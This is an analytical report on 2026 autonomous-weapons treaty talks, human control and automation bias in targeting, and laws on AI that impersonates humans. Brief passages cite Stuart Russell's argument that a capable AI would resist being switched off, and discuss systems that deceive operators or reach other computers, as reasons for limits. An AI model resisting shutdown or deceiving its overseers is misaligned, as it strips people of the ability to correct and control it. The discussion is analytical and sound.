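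Bangladesh's delegate gave the most realistic account of the politics, telling the group that arms control is "a calculation of security" and that states restrict weapons when this serves them better than keeping the weapons. By that calculation, governments that expect to lead in autonomous weapons have little reason to support a ban, whatever they think of the legal arguments.

### The October vote and the November mandate

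More than half of the convention's members support negotiating a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By early September the number had reached 76, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of those states were members of the convention.

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes a Red Cross statement describing it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The committee decides by majority vote, and its resolutions are not binding. The states in the minority could still refuse in Geneva, where the negotiations would take place.

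The Review Conference opened there on 16 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The United States wanted five years, according to HeadTopics. Some delegations also rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

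On 21 November the conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and may propose a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity. António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

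The mandate is a modest advance on the previous one, which let the experts draft only elements of an instrument. But it leaves the central disagreement for 2028, when governments that oppose a treaty can still block it. Germany told the news site heise online that it would join negotiations on a binding protocol, but did not rule out supporting a different mandate if other states could agree on one.

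If the new group fails, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as the supporters of the mine and cluster munition treaties did. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A separate treaty could include the ban on targeting people and restore the rules on manufacturing, because its opponents would have no veto. It would bind only the states that joined, probably without the United States, Russia and Israel.

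## Human control, and what becomes of a ban as AI improves

The bans on AI in nuclear launch and on autonomous weapons both exempt a system that a person controls. For the nuclear powers, control means that a leader decides whether to launch. The draft rules in the Geneva talks do not cover a weapon if people have chosen its specific target, and they require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over a weapon that chooses its own. How much either ban would achieve depends on what counts as control, and governments use the word for at least three different arrangements.

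### Approval, supervision and limits set beforehand

Under approval, the strictest arrangement, a machine may propose an action, but nothing happens until a person agrees to that particular action. Under supervision, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With advance limits, people decide before launch where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what kinds of target, and nobody has to watch it afterwards. Military writers often describe approval as having a human "in the loop" and supervision as having a human "on the loop".

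Approval is a real check only if the person has time, evidence and the freedom to refuse. Supervision requires enough time to step in between the machine's choice and the strike. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers ten kilometres in about 33 seconds, so a sailor supervising a ship's automatic gun might notice a mistake but could hardly investigate it. Supervision also needs a working radio link, which an enemy may jam. Limits set beforehand avoid both problems but depend on circumstances staying the same, which was Ireland's worry about targets chosen in advance.

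Governments disagreed about these arrangements at an online meeting in May 2025. Varella's (2025) *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* records that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany did not think the law always required direct control. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before a weapon selects its target. Human Rights Watch answered that people must exercise control at the time of attack, because someone must weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military advantage, and both can change quickly. It added that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it. Another group, the Interagency Institute, warned that control is meaningful only if operations move slowly enough for people to follow.

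The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The American delegation argued that the law of armed conflict contains no such requirement and that control is only one way of complying with it. Britain and Australia agreed that control is not a separate legal duty but still supported the phrase. South Korea wanted a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stayed. Its request was reasonable, because a commander who reads "context-appropriate" learns that the right amount of control varies, but not how to determine that amount.

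Several delegations also distinguished judgement from control. Australia described judgement as the decision to use a particular weapon in a particular operation, and control as the measures that determine the weapon's effects, such as testing and preset parameters. An officer can exercise judgement without control, for example by thinking carefully before launching a weapon she cannot recall. She can also have complete control over a strike she has not thought about.

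### The measures in the Geneva text

Under the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure judgement and control through measures that include the following:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and takes ethical considerations into account
- effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, for instance because they have limited the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
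- mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only

None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike. Most are limits set in advance, and the "and/or" makes supervision optional, so a munition that nobody can recall would comply if it disabled itself after an hour. Such limits may be enough for a munition that hunts radars at sea. The word "should" makes the measures recommendations, and states may choose others.

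Under another part of the text, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, provide understandable displays and prevent automation bias "as much as possible". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, warned that simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that nobody could reliably test more complex ones this way. If so, the commander of a complex weapon could follow the recommended procedure and still not know what the weapon will do.

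### An officer who approves targets in seconds

Suppose a program searches drone video and phone records for enemy positions and sends an officer 300 proposed targets in an hour, which gives her 12 seconds for each. Her screen shows a map, a confidence score and a button. She approves 295 of the targets, and aircraft bomb them.

This arrangement formally meets all three standards. A person approved every strike, she could have stopped any of them, and her superiors had limited the program to one district and a few types of target. But if she had no time to examine the evidence, the program in effect selected nearly all the targets.

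The Geneva text covers neither the program nor the bomb. As Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), decision-support software only informs a human decision, and a person approved the bomb's specific target. The ordinary duty to do everything feasible to verify a target still applies, so the officer or her commander may have broken the law of armed conflict. But a prosecutor would have to show that more checking was feasible during a battle, and the new rules would not help prove that.

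Armies already use such programs. Israel used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to generate recommended targets (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on each target Lavender recommended. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. If they are right, haste doesn't explain that case, but the gap in the ban remains. A commander who tells his staff to accept any target above a certain score has already decided on all of those targets, and the staff who approve each one exercise little judgment of their own.

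The American Maven Smart System shows how much faster targeting can become. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in an Army corps used it to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly delivered information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. This speed means that fewer people see each target before the strike. It doesn't by itself show that anyone checked carelessly, since software can also take over work that never involved judgement.

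The Geneva text says states should prevent automation bias in the use of autonomous weapons, but the bias is easiest to recognise in someone like this officer, who receives a recommendation and must accept or reject it. When a weapon selects its own targets, there may be no recommendation for anyone to see. Automation bias can still affect an officer who decides to launch the weapon or an operator who supervises it, and Stop Killer Robots has asked states to discuss at which points the risk would arise.

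### What experiments on automation bias have found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. Except in control rounds, they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice correct or incorrect at random.

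Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those moderately familiar and 22 per cent for those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures measure willingness to switch, and switching was sometimes right.

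In May 2025 the researchers repeated the task with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for skill and background.

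Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the difference but say that their study can't prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust the bigger problem. But that figure probably includes people who kept their answer because the adviser agreed with it, since the 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with an AI adviser.

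Participants deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). They saw eight aerial images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, for 650 milliseconds each. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot then gave a random opinion, and they chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 people). Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second.

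The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. Participants had also recorded their own answer before hearing the robot's, so requiring officers to do the same would not be enough to prevent deference. But participants couldn't look at the marked image again, whereas the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. The different results suggest that people resist wrong advice better when they have independent evidence, although the tasks and participants also differed in other ways. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

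Working with an adviser for months doesn't necessarily remove its influence. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. Of these 30, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But there was no sign that the robot was more persuasive than the human, and replacing an army's software with human analysts would not by itself remove the problem.

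Experiments with chatbots suggest the same. In three experiments with more than 1,300 participants (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* tested how people solved reasoning problems with a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers. In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time (Futurism, *Just Giving Up*). In another with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). Wrong advice reduced accuracy with or without time pressure, and incentives did not remove the effect. More time alone might therefore not stop the officer with 300 targets from following wrong advice, although these experiments used puzzles in which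 no lives were at stake.

Experts are less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but they still do. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made pathologists rely more on AI advice, and that more experienced pathologists tended to rely on it less.

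Screen design can also affect whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort. An officer who can approve a target with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it also faces extra effort to correct the AI.

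*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring evidence from a hospital trial. Researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. The doctors could question and examine their patients, so they had plenty of evidence besides the chatbot's. The result suggests that laboratory studies may exaggerate how often professionals simply copy an AI, though the chatbot may still have influenced the doctors.

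### When soldiers trusted the Patriot

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's automated systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe had failed. Horowitz and Kahn write that an error in an automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and that an established practice of relying on the automated settings contributed to them. Soldiers were operating the batteries, so a rule requiring only that a person be present would not have prevented the deaths.

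The organisation shares the blame with the individuals. If an army's procedures tell soldiers to trust the machine by default, a soldier who does so is following orders as well as showing a bias. A useful standard of control would therefore cover procedures, including how many targets one person may approve in an hour and what evidence she must see besides the recommendation. Supervisors could also add known mistakes to the target list, without any risk of a strike, and count how many she catches. If she approves 18 of 20 such mistakes, her approval isn't working as a check.

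A more accurate program might make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program is wrong about 10 per cent of its targets and officers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, so 2 per cent of its proposals are mistakes that nobody catches. Engineers then cut the program's error rate to 2 per cent, but officers who hardly ever see a mistake check less carefully and catch only 10 per cent of them. Uncaught mistakes now make up 1.8 per cent of proposals, almost as many as before, even though the program makes a fifth as many errors.

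### Opposite fears behind the same bans

People who think AI is too unreliable for war and people who think it may become too capable can support the same bans, because neither group wants AI to control weapons now.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argues that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Other scholars are more worried about misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues name Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, and Ingvild Bode and Ishmael Bhila, among those who warn that decision-support tools could turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of a machine's output.

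By contrast, two of Stuart Russell's concerns assume that the technology works. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the objective once it was off. His best-known objection to autonomous weapons concerns a more immediate danger, that a small group could launch enormous numbers of them without an army.

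A third group would object even to a weapon that was accurate and easy to switch off. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines, which have no morality and cannot die, should not hold the power of life and death over people. He and the philosopher Peter Asaro considered such killings wrong partly because the victim dies after a calculation, without any human having considered whether to kill him. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible if a weapon that made its own choices committed a war crime.

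### How long each reason lasts

The argument from error has two premises. An army should not use a weapon that kills civilians by mistake more often than the alternative would, and autonomous weapons do kill civilians more often. The second premise depends on how accurate the weapons currently are. As they improve, it becomes false for more and more of them, and a ban that relies on it loses its justification. The first premise then begins to count against the ban, because an army that sends soldiers when a machine would make fewer mistakes puts civilians at greater risk.

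Two things delay this result. A system that scores well in tests may do worse against smoke, camouflage and an enemy who studies its weaknesses. Better weapons may also lead armies to strike more often. If the error rate falls from 4 to 2 per cent while the number of strikes grows from 250 to 1,000, mistaken strikes rise from 10 to 20. But neither problem makes error a permanent reason for a ban, because a government could address the first with evidence from the field and the second with a limit on strikes.

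The argument from loss of control, by contrast, gets stronger as AI improves, if its two premises are true. The first is that people should not give weapons to a system they might be unable to stop or correct, and the second is that more capable systems are harder to stop or correct. The second premise is weaker. A missile that recognises radars better is no harder to switch off than the previous model. A system becomes harder to restrain when it can plan, deceive its operators or gain access to other computers, and a weapon can become more accurate without any of these abilities. Methods of controlling AI may also improve. The argument supports limits on general capabilities at least as much as a ban on weapons, because a system that can defeat its operators' attempts to stop it is dangerous even if nobody has armed it.

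According to the argument from dignity, killing a person is wrong unless another person has considered and decided on it, and an autonomous weapon kills without such a decision. Greater accuracy does not weaken this argument for a ban, because even a weapon that never hit a civilian would kill soldiers without that decision.

The usual objection is that war already kills people with little consideration for them. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunner at least decided to fire on that trench at that moment, though this makes the difference one of degree. A harder objection is that an accurate machine would save lives. If a ban meant that a hundred more civilians died, its supporters would have to explain why how some people are killed matters more than how many others die. The argument doesn't weaken as AI improves, but acting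 on it means giving up more lives that machines could have saved.

Accountability is often grouped with dignity, but unlike dignity, it depends on how the weapon changes. A commander can fairly answer for a more predictable weapon because he can foresee what it will do, but not for a more independent one. Governments can also settle part of the question by law. The December text of the GGE on LAWS provides that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines and that states must ensure individual accountability. This makes sure that someone is liable, but it doesn't fully answer Sparrow, who doubted that blaming that person would be fair.

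The decision to launch nuclear weapons shows another reason to keep a ban even as AI improves. More reliable software would reduce the danger of false alarms, but a leader who knew for certain that missiles were coming would still have to decide whether to kill millions of people in return. That decision is moral and political, and more accurate sensors don't make it easier to justify leaving it to a machine.

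### Arkin's case for machines that obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used the argument from error to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he claimed that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and could report violations it observes. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them.

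He compared robots with real soldiers, not ideal ones. In a 2006 US Army survey he cites of troops in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He also uses the case of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the information they had to fit that expectation. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output. The Vincennes and Patriot cases show that adding a person can either remove a mistake or introduce one.

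Sharkey replies that the laws of war contain no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. A soldier may have to judge whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals. Computers now recognise objects far better than when Arkin was writing, which weakens Sharkey's point about poor vision. The point about intentions is less affected, because recognising a rifle doesn't reveal why the man is carrying it.

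Human Rights Watch answered in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that emotions also restrain soldiers. Compassion can stop someone from firing when the rules would allow it, and troops sometimes refuse to shoot at their own people. A robot that reliably follows its rules will also follow rules set by a dictator. This danger remains however accurate the robot is, and it becomes more worrying as robots get better at obeying.

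Arkin's comparison also leaves out an option. If software can recognise an unlawful attack, an army could install it on weapons that soldiers fire and let it block their shots but not choose targets. Automation bias would do less harm to civilians here, because a mistaken veto would leave someone alive. A soldier could die, however, if the software stopped him from defending himself. Still, an army could get much of the restraint that Arkin promises while leaving the decision to attack to humans.

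Arkin has supported a moratorium on using such weapons until they meet the standard he describes. This fits his premises, since a moratorium can end when the evidence changes. Justifying a permanent ban would require one of the other reasons.

### Different reasons, different wording

Each reason for a ban leads to a different rule. The table compares them with the nearest provision in the December text.

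| Reason | Rule that fits it | Nearest provision in the text | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No weapon with unpredictable effects | Ban on use when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | More weapons become lawful |
| Misplaced trust | Time and independent evidence for every approval | Recommendation to prevent automation bias | The rule may matter more |
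| Loss of control | No weapon that can change its own mission or resist being switched off | Recommendations on mission parameters and deactivation | Compliance may become harder to ensure |
| Dignity | No weapon that targets people | Recommendation to restrict use to military objects | None |
| Accountability | A commander answers for each use | Duty to ensure individual accountability | Depends on whether the commander can foresee the weapon's actions |

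A ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons covers fewer weapons as engineering improves, even if no one amends it. People who fear only error should welcome this, because the ban stops applying when the reason for it does. For those who object on grounds of dignity, it is a serious flaw, because the ban would allow a machine that kills soldiers predictably. The Red Cross would forbid both unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, so its proposal doesn't depend on only one of these objections.

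Supporters of a lasting ban sometimes defend it with a reason that may weaken as AI improves. Stop Killer Robots gives bias as a key reason to ban weapons that target people, because biased software could kill members of marginalised groups more often. The campaign argues that developers can reduce such bias but never eliminate it. Even if that is true, a government could reply that soldiers are biased too and that its machine is less so. The campaign would then need the argument from dignity to defend the same ban.

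An objection based on dignity could rest most easily on the Martens clause, which the drafters took from older treaties. Where no specific rule applies, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Because it mentions combatants, it could support an objection to machines that kill soldiers, but it is too general for a weapons designer to work out what to avoid.

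These groups will find it hardest to stay allied when negotiators discuss exceptions. An exception for weapons that make fewer mistakes than trained soldiers would satisfy people who worry about error, but not those who object on grounds of dignity. It would also admit the most capable systems first, and those are the systems that people who fear a loss of control most want to exclude.

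## AI that passes for a human being

AI impersonation leads people to believe they are dealing with a person when there is only a machine. This differs from the worry about autonomous weapons, which is that the person supposedly in charge isn't really deciding anything.

The word "impersonation" covers two wrongs. An AI can pass for a human without imitating anyone in particular, as when a customer-service chatbot calls itself Anna, or it can pass for a specific real person, as when a clone of a son's voice is used to ask his parents for money. The chatbot wrongs only the callers it deceives, and telling them it is an AI ends the deception. The cloned voice also wrongs the son. Labeling the voice as artificial would protect his parents but give him no say in how his voice is used, so a rule that protects him has to require his consent.

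Lawmakers could ban either wrong as a use, a behaviour or a capability:

| | Passing for some human | Passing for a particular person |
|---|---|---|
| Use ban | Nobody may use AI to make others think they are dealing with a human | Nobody may use AI to copy a person without that person's consent |
| Behavioural rule | The system never claims to be human | The system never presents itself as a real person |
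| Capability limit | No system may be realistic enough to deceive | No system may be able to clone a voice or a face |

A behavioural rule against passing for a human can be more or less strict. It might only forbid a system from claiming to be human, require it to admit to being an AI when asked, or require it to say so without being asked. The World Economic Forum paper by Russell and colleagues lists its rule under the heading "No impersonating a human", but the text beneath requires systems to disclose that they are not human, which is the strictest version. A chatbot called Anna that never volunteers that it is an AI would break that version but could comply with the other two.

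Almost nobody proposes limiting the capability itself. The ability to deceive people in conversation is mostly the ability to converse well, so developers could hardly remove one and keep the other. Film dubbing, audiobooks and actors who have lost their voices also need realistic synthetic speech. A limit would need a threshold for "realistic enough", and experiments suggest that none can be found by examining the model alone.

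### How often machines fool people

The obvious way to set a threshold is the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and then decides which is the human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known recent results. Jones and Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games when it was told to adopt a persona. Guessing would have produced 50 per cent, so the judges found the machine more convincing than the real person. In their earlier study, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, while real humans did so in 66 per cent. Jannai and colleagues had more than 1.5 million players chat for two minutes with a person or a bot, and those who faced a bot recognised it 60 per cent of the time.

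These tests were in English, and the models did well only with elaborate instructions. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because training data contains less Finnish and everyday Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. In May 2026, 36 participants in Finland each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. Of the 36, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 took ChatGPT for the human and 3 were undecided.

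The researchers count this as a pass because the result does not differ significantly from chance. With only 36 judges, that is a lenient criterion, because the data are also compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue for the judges.

In 23 rounds, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. Two of these judgements were correct and 15 were wrong. The machine had usually written the colloquial answer. Judges did better when they asked about memories and tastes or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

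A capability limit would therefore depend on what the public believes about AI. ChatGPT 5.2 passed partly because Finns thought a machine couldn't write like them. Once they learn it can, the model may fail the same test, and a regulator would then have to declare it safe even though nobody had changed it.

Copying a particular person is harder, at least in writing. Wellyanto and colleagues gave a language model ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it imitate the researcher in chats of up to ten minutes. Friends and colleagues of the researcher picked the real person over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, the machine competed against a friend imitating the researcher, and the judges preferred the machine in 7. With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study can't show whether the machine is better or worse than a friend.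 The paper also cites the *Individual Turing Test*, in which current methods failed with people who knew the target but did far better with strangers.

The rules of Wellyanto's game barred questions such as what birthday present the judge had given the target. Parents who receive a suspicious call can ask such questions. But they hear a familiar voice, which these text experiments did not test, and a caller who claims to be in trouble gives them little time to think.

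### Dennett's argument against counterfeit people

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to punish the makers of such systems as societies punish forgers. His essay *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023) can be set out in five steps:

1. Societies treat forging money as a serious crime because it undermines the trust on which they depend.
2. AI now lets anybody make counterfeit people, and they are hard to resist, because humans instinctively attribute beliefs and wishes to whatever behaves like a person.
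3. The most powerful companies, individuals and governments will use counterfeit people to control our attention and exploit our fears.
4. Democracy depends on the "informed (not misinformed) consent of the governed", which people manipulated in this way cannot give.
5. The law should therefore forbid people to make counterfeit people or pass them on.

Dennett also proposed watermarks, hidden marks that would let a device recognise artificial content, much as banknotes carry features that stop copiers from reproducing them. According to *Dennett on AI*, a summary on the philosophy site Daily Nous, he wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling the marks, and he wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products or of products that others made with them.

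The comparison with money supports less than Dennett concludes. A forged note does harm because people take it for a real one, and a copy stamped "specimen" is harmless. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that tells people it is a chatbot isn't counterfeit, however human it sounds. The first two steps of the argument support a duty to label AI, which Dennett's watermarks would help meet, but not a ban on realism.

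The third step, about power, doesn't depend on AI posing as human. A social media feed captures attention without pretending to be anybody, so even a perfect ban on counterfeit people would leave much of that danger in place. The philosopher Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist and disputes the fourth step, arguing that democracy requires consent but not well-informed consent. Voters have always known little about much of what governments do. Dennett could reply that ignorance is different from deliberate deception, and his words "not misinformed" suggest he had this difference in mind.

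Other objections concern a ban's effects on speech. A law against making artificial people would apply to novelists who use AI for dialogue and to satirists who mimic politicians. It could also make it harder for people to speak anonymously, since a website can enforce a rule on bots only by finding out which users are human.

Some people also want the illusion, and may choose an AI companion or agree to be copied. Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel built a chatbot from Dennett's writings, then asked experts to tell its answers to ten questions from Dennett's. The experts did better than chance but were sometimes fooled. Nobody was wronged, because Dennett took part and the experts knew that some of the answers were artificial. Consent is more complicated when the copy draws on private messages, as in the experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, because other people wrote part of the correspondence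 and may never have agreed to its use.

In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett argued that we are justified in treating something as if it had beliefs when that helps us predict it. A Daily Nous reader asked what grounds he then has for objecting if it is useful to treat counterfeit people as real. But it can be useful to treat something as a thinker even if it is not a person. A caller may predict Anna's replies very well by supposing that it wants to help, and still be wrong to think that anyone has made a promise and will be ashamed to break it.

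### The disclosure rules in Article 50

European law adopts something like Dennett's remedy, but without his penalties. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces Article 50 of the AI Act as amended in July 2026. The article contains three relevant duties, which apply in different circumstances.

Paragraph 1 applies to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction. Disclosure is unnecessary if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find this obvious in the circumstances. Failing to disclose is otherwise a breach, even without a false statement or an intention to deceive.

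Paragraph 2 requires providers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Under paragraph 4, whoever uses a system to make a "deep fake" must disclose that the content is artificial. A deep fake is an image, recording or video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition excludes written text, so a chatbot that imitates a named person's emails is not making a deep fake. If the work is evidently artistic or satirical, the disclosure is still required but can be made in a way that doesn't spoil it.

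The paragraph on deep fakes does not mention consent. A company that clones a singer's voice must label the result whether or not she agreed, and labeling it is enough to comply. The duty to label applies only to people who use AI professionally, so it does not cover a teenager who fakes a teacher's voice to amuse friends, though other laws may.

The European Commission has published guidelines on how to read the article, though Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that they are not binding. The guidelines require the provider to show that it is obvious people are dealing with an AI, and they call for a narrow reading of that exception. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines* gives examples from the draft, which treated coding assistants for professionals and characters in video games as probably obvious, but not helpdesk chatbots. The guidelines also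 exempt customised artificial voices for people with impaired speech, such as an actor who has lost his voice, from machine-readable marking, provided the voices don't alter the meaning.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The guidelines took longer. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By November, the Commission had posted translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

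### California, China and Tennessee

California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California online with "intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity", but only if the bot's user also aims to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. A bot that poses as a human but truthfully describes the mattress it is selling arguably complies, as does one that lies only to befriend someone. Researchers sometimes overstate the law by citing it as a general duty on AI systems to identify themselves.

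The state's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, drops the test of intent. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that a companion is human, the operator must give clear notice that it is not. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must repeat the notice and suggest a break at least every three hours. The law is a hybrid because it defines a companion partly by capability, as a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes bots used only for customer service.

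China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and communication to interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to tell users prominently that they were dealing with an AI, and remind them when they logged in again or showed signs of dependence. The draft also prohibited services that imitate the relatives of elderly users, even if the services were labelled as AI. Such outright bans on imitating particular people are rare.

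Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects the person whose voice or likeness someone copies. Anyone who publishes a person's voice, real or simulated, knowing that the person has not authorised it, is liable. The Act also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. It probably doesn't cover a general voice model that can clone anyone, because copying a particular person isn't the model's main purpose. It may not cover the son's clone either, because a private telephone call is arguably not a publication, so prosecutors would use fraud law instead.

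| Rule | What triggers it | Who must obey | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | A system meant to interact with people doesn't reveal that it is an AI, and this isn't obvious | Provider | Only the system's intended use |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | A deep fake without disclosure | Professional user | No |
| California, 2019 | A bot misleads someone about its identity and its message, for a sale or a vote | Person using the bot | Yes |
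| California, companions | A reasonable person would think the companion human, and there is no notice | Operator | No |
| China, draft of December 2025 | A human-like emotional service without notices | Provider | No |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Unauthorised publication of a voice or likeness, or a tool made mainly for that | Publisher or distributor | Knowledge that permission is missing |

The rules without an intent test are much easier to enforce. An official can open a chat and see whether there is a notice, but a prosecutor applying California's 2019 law needs evidence of what the bot's user was trying to achieve. However, rules without an intent test also burden people who never meant to mislead anybody.

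### Whether models admit to being AI

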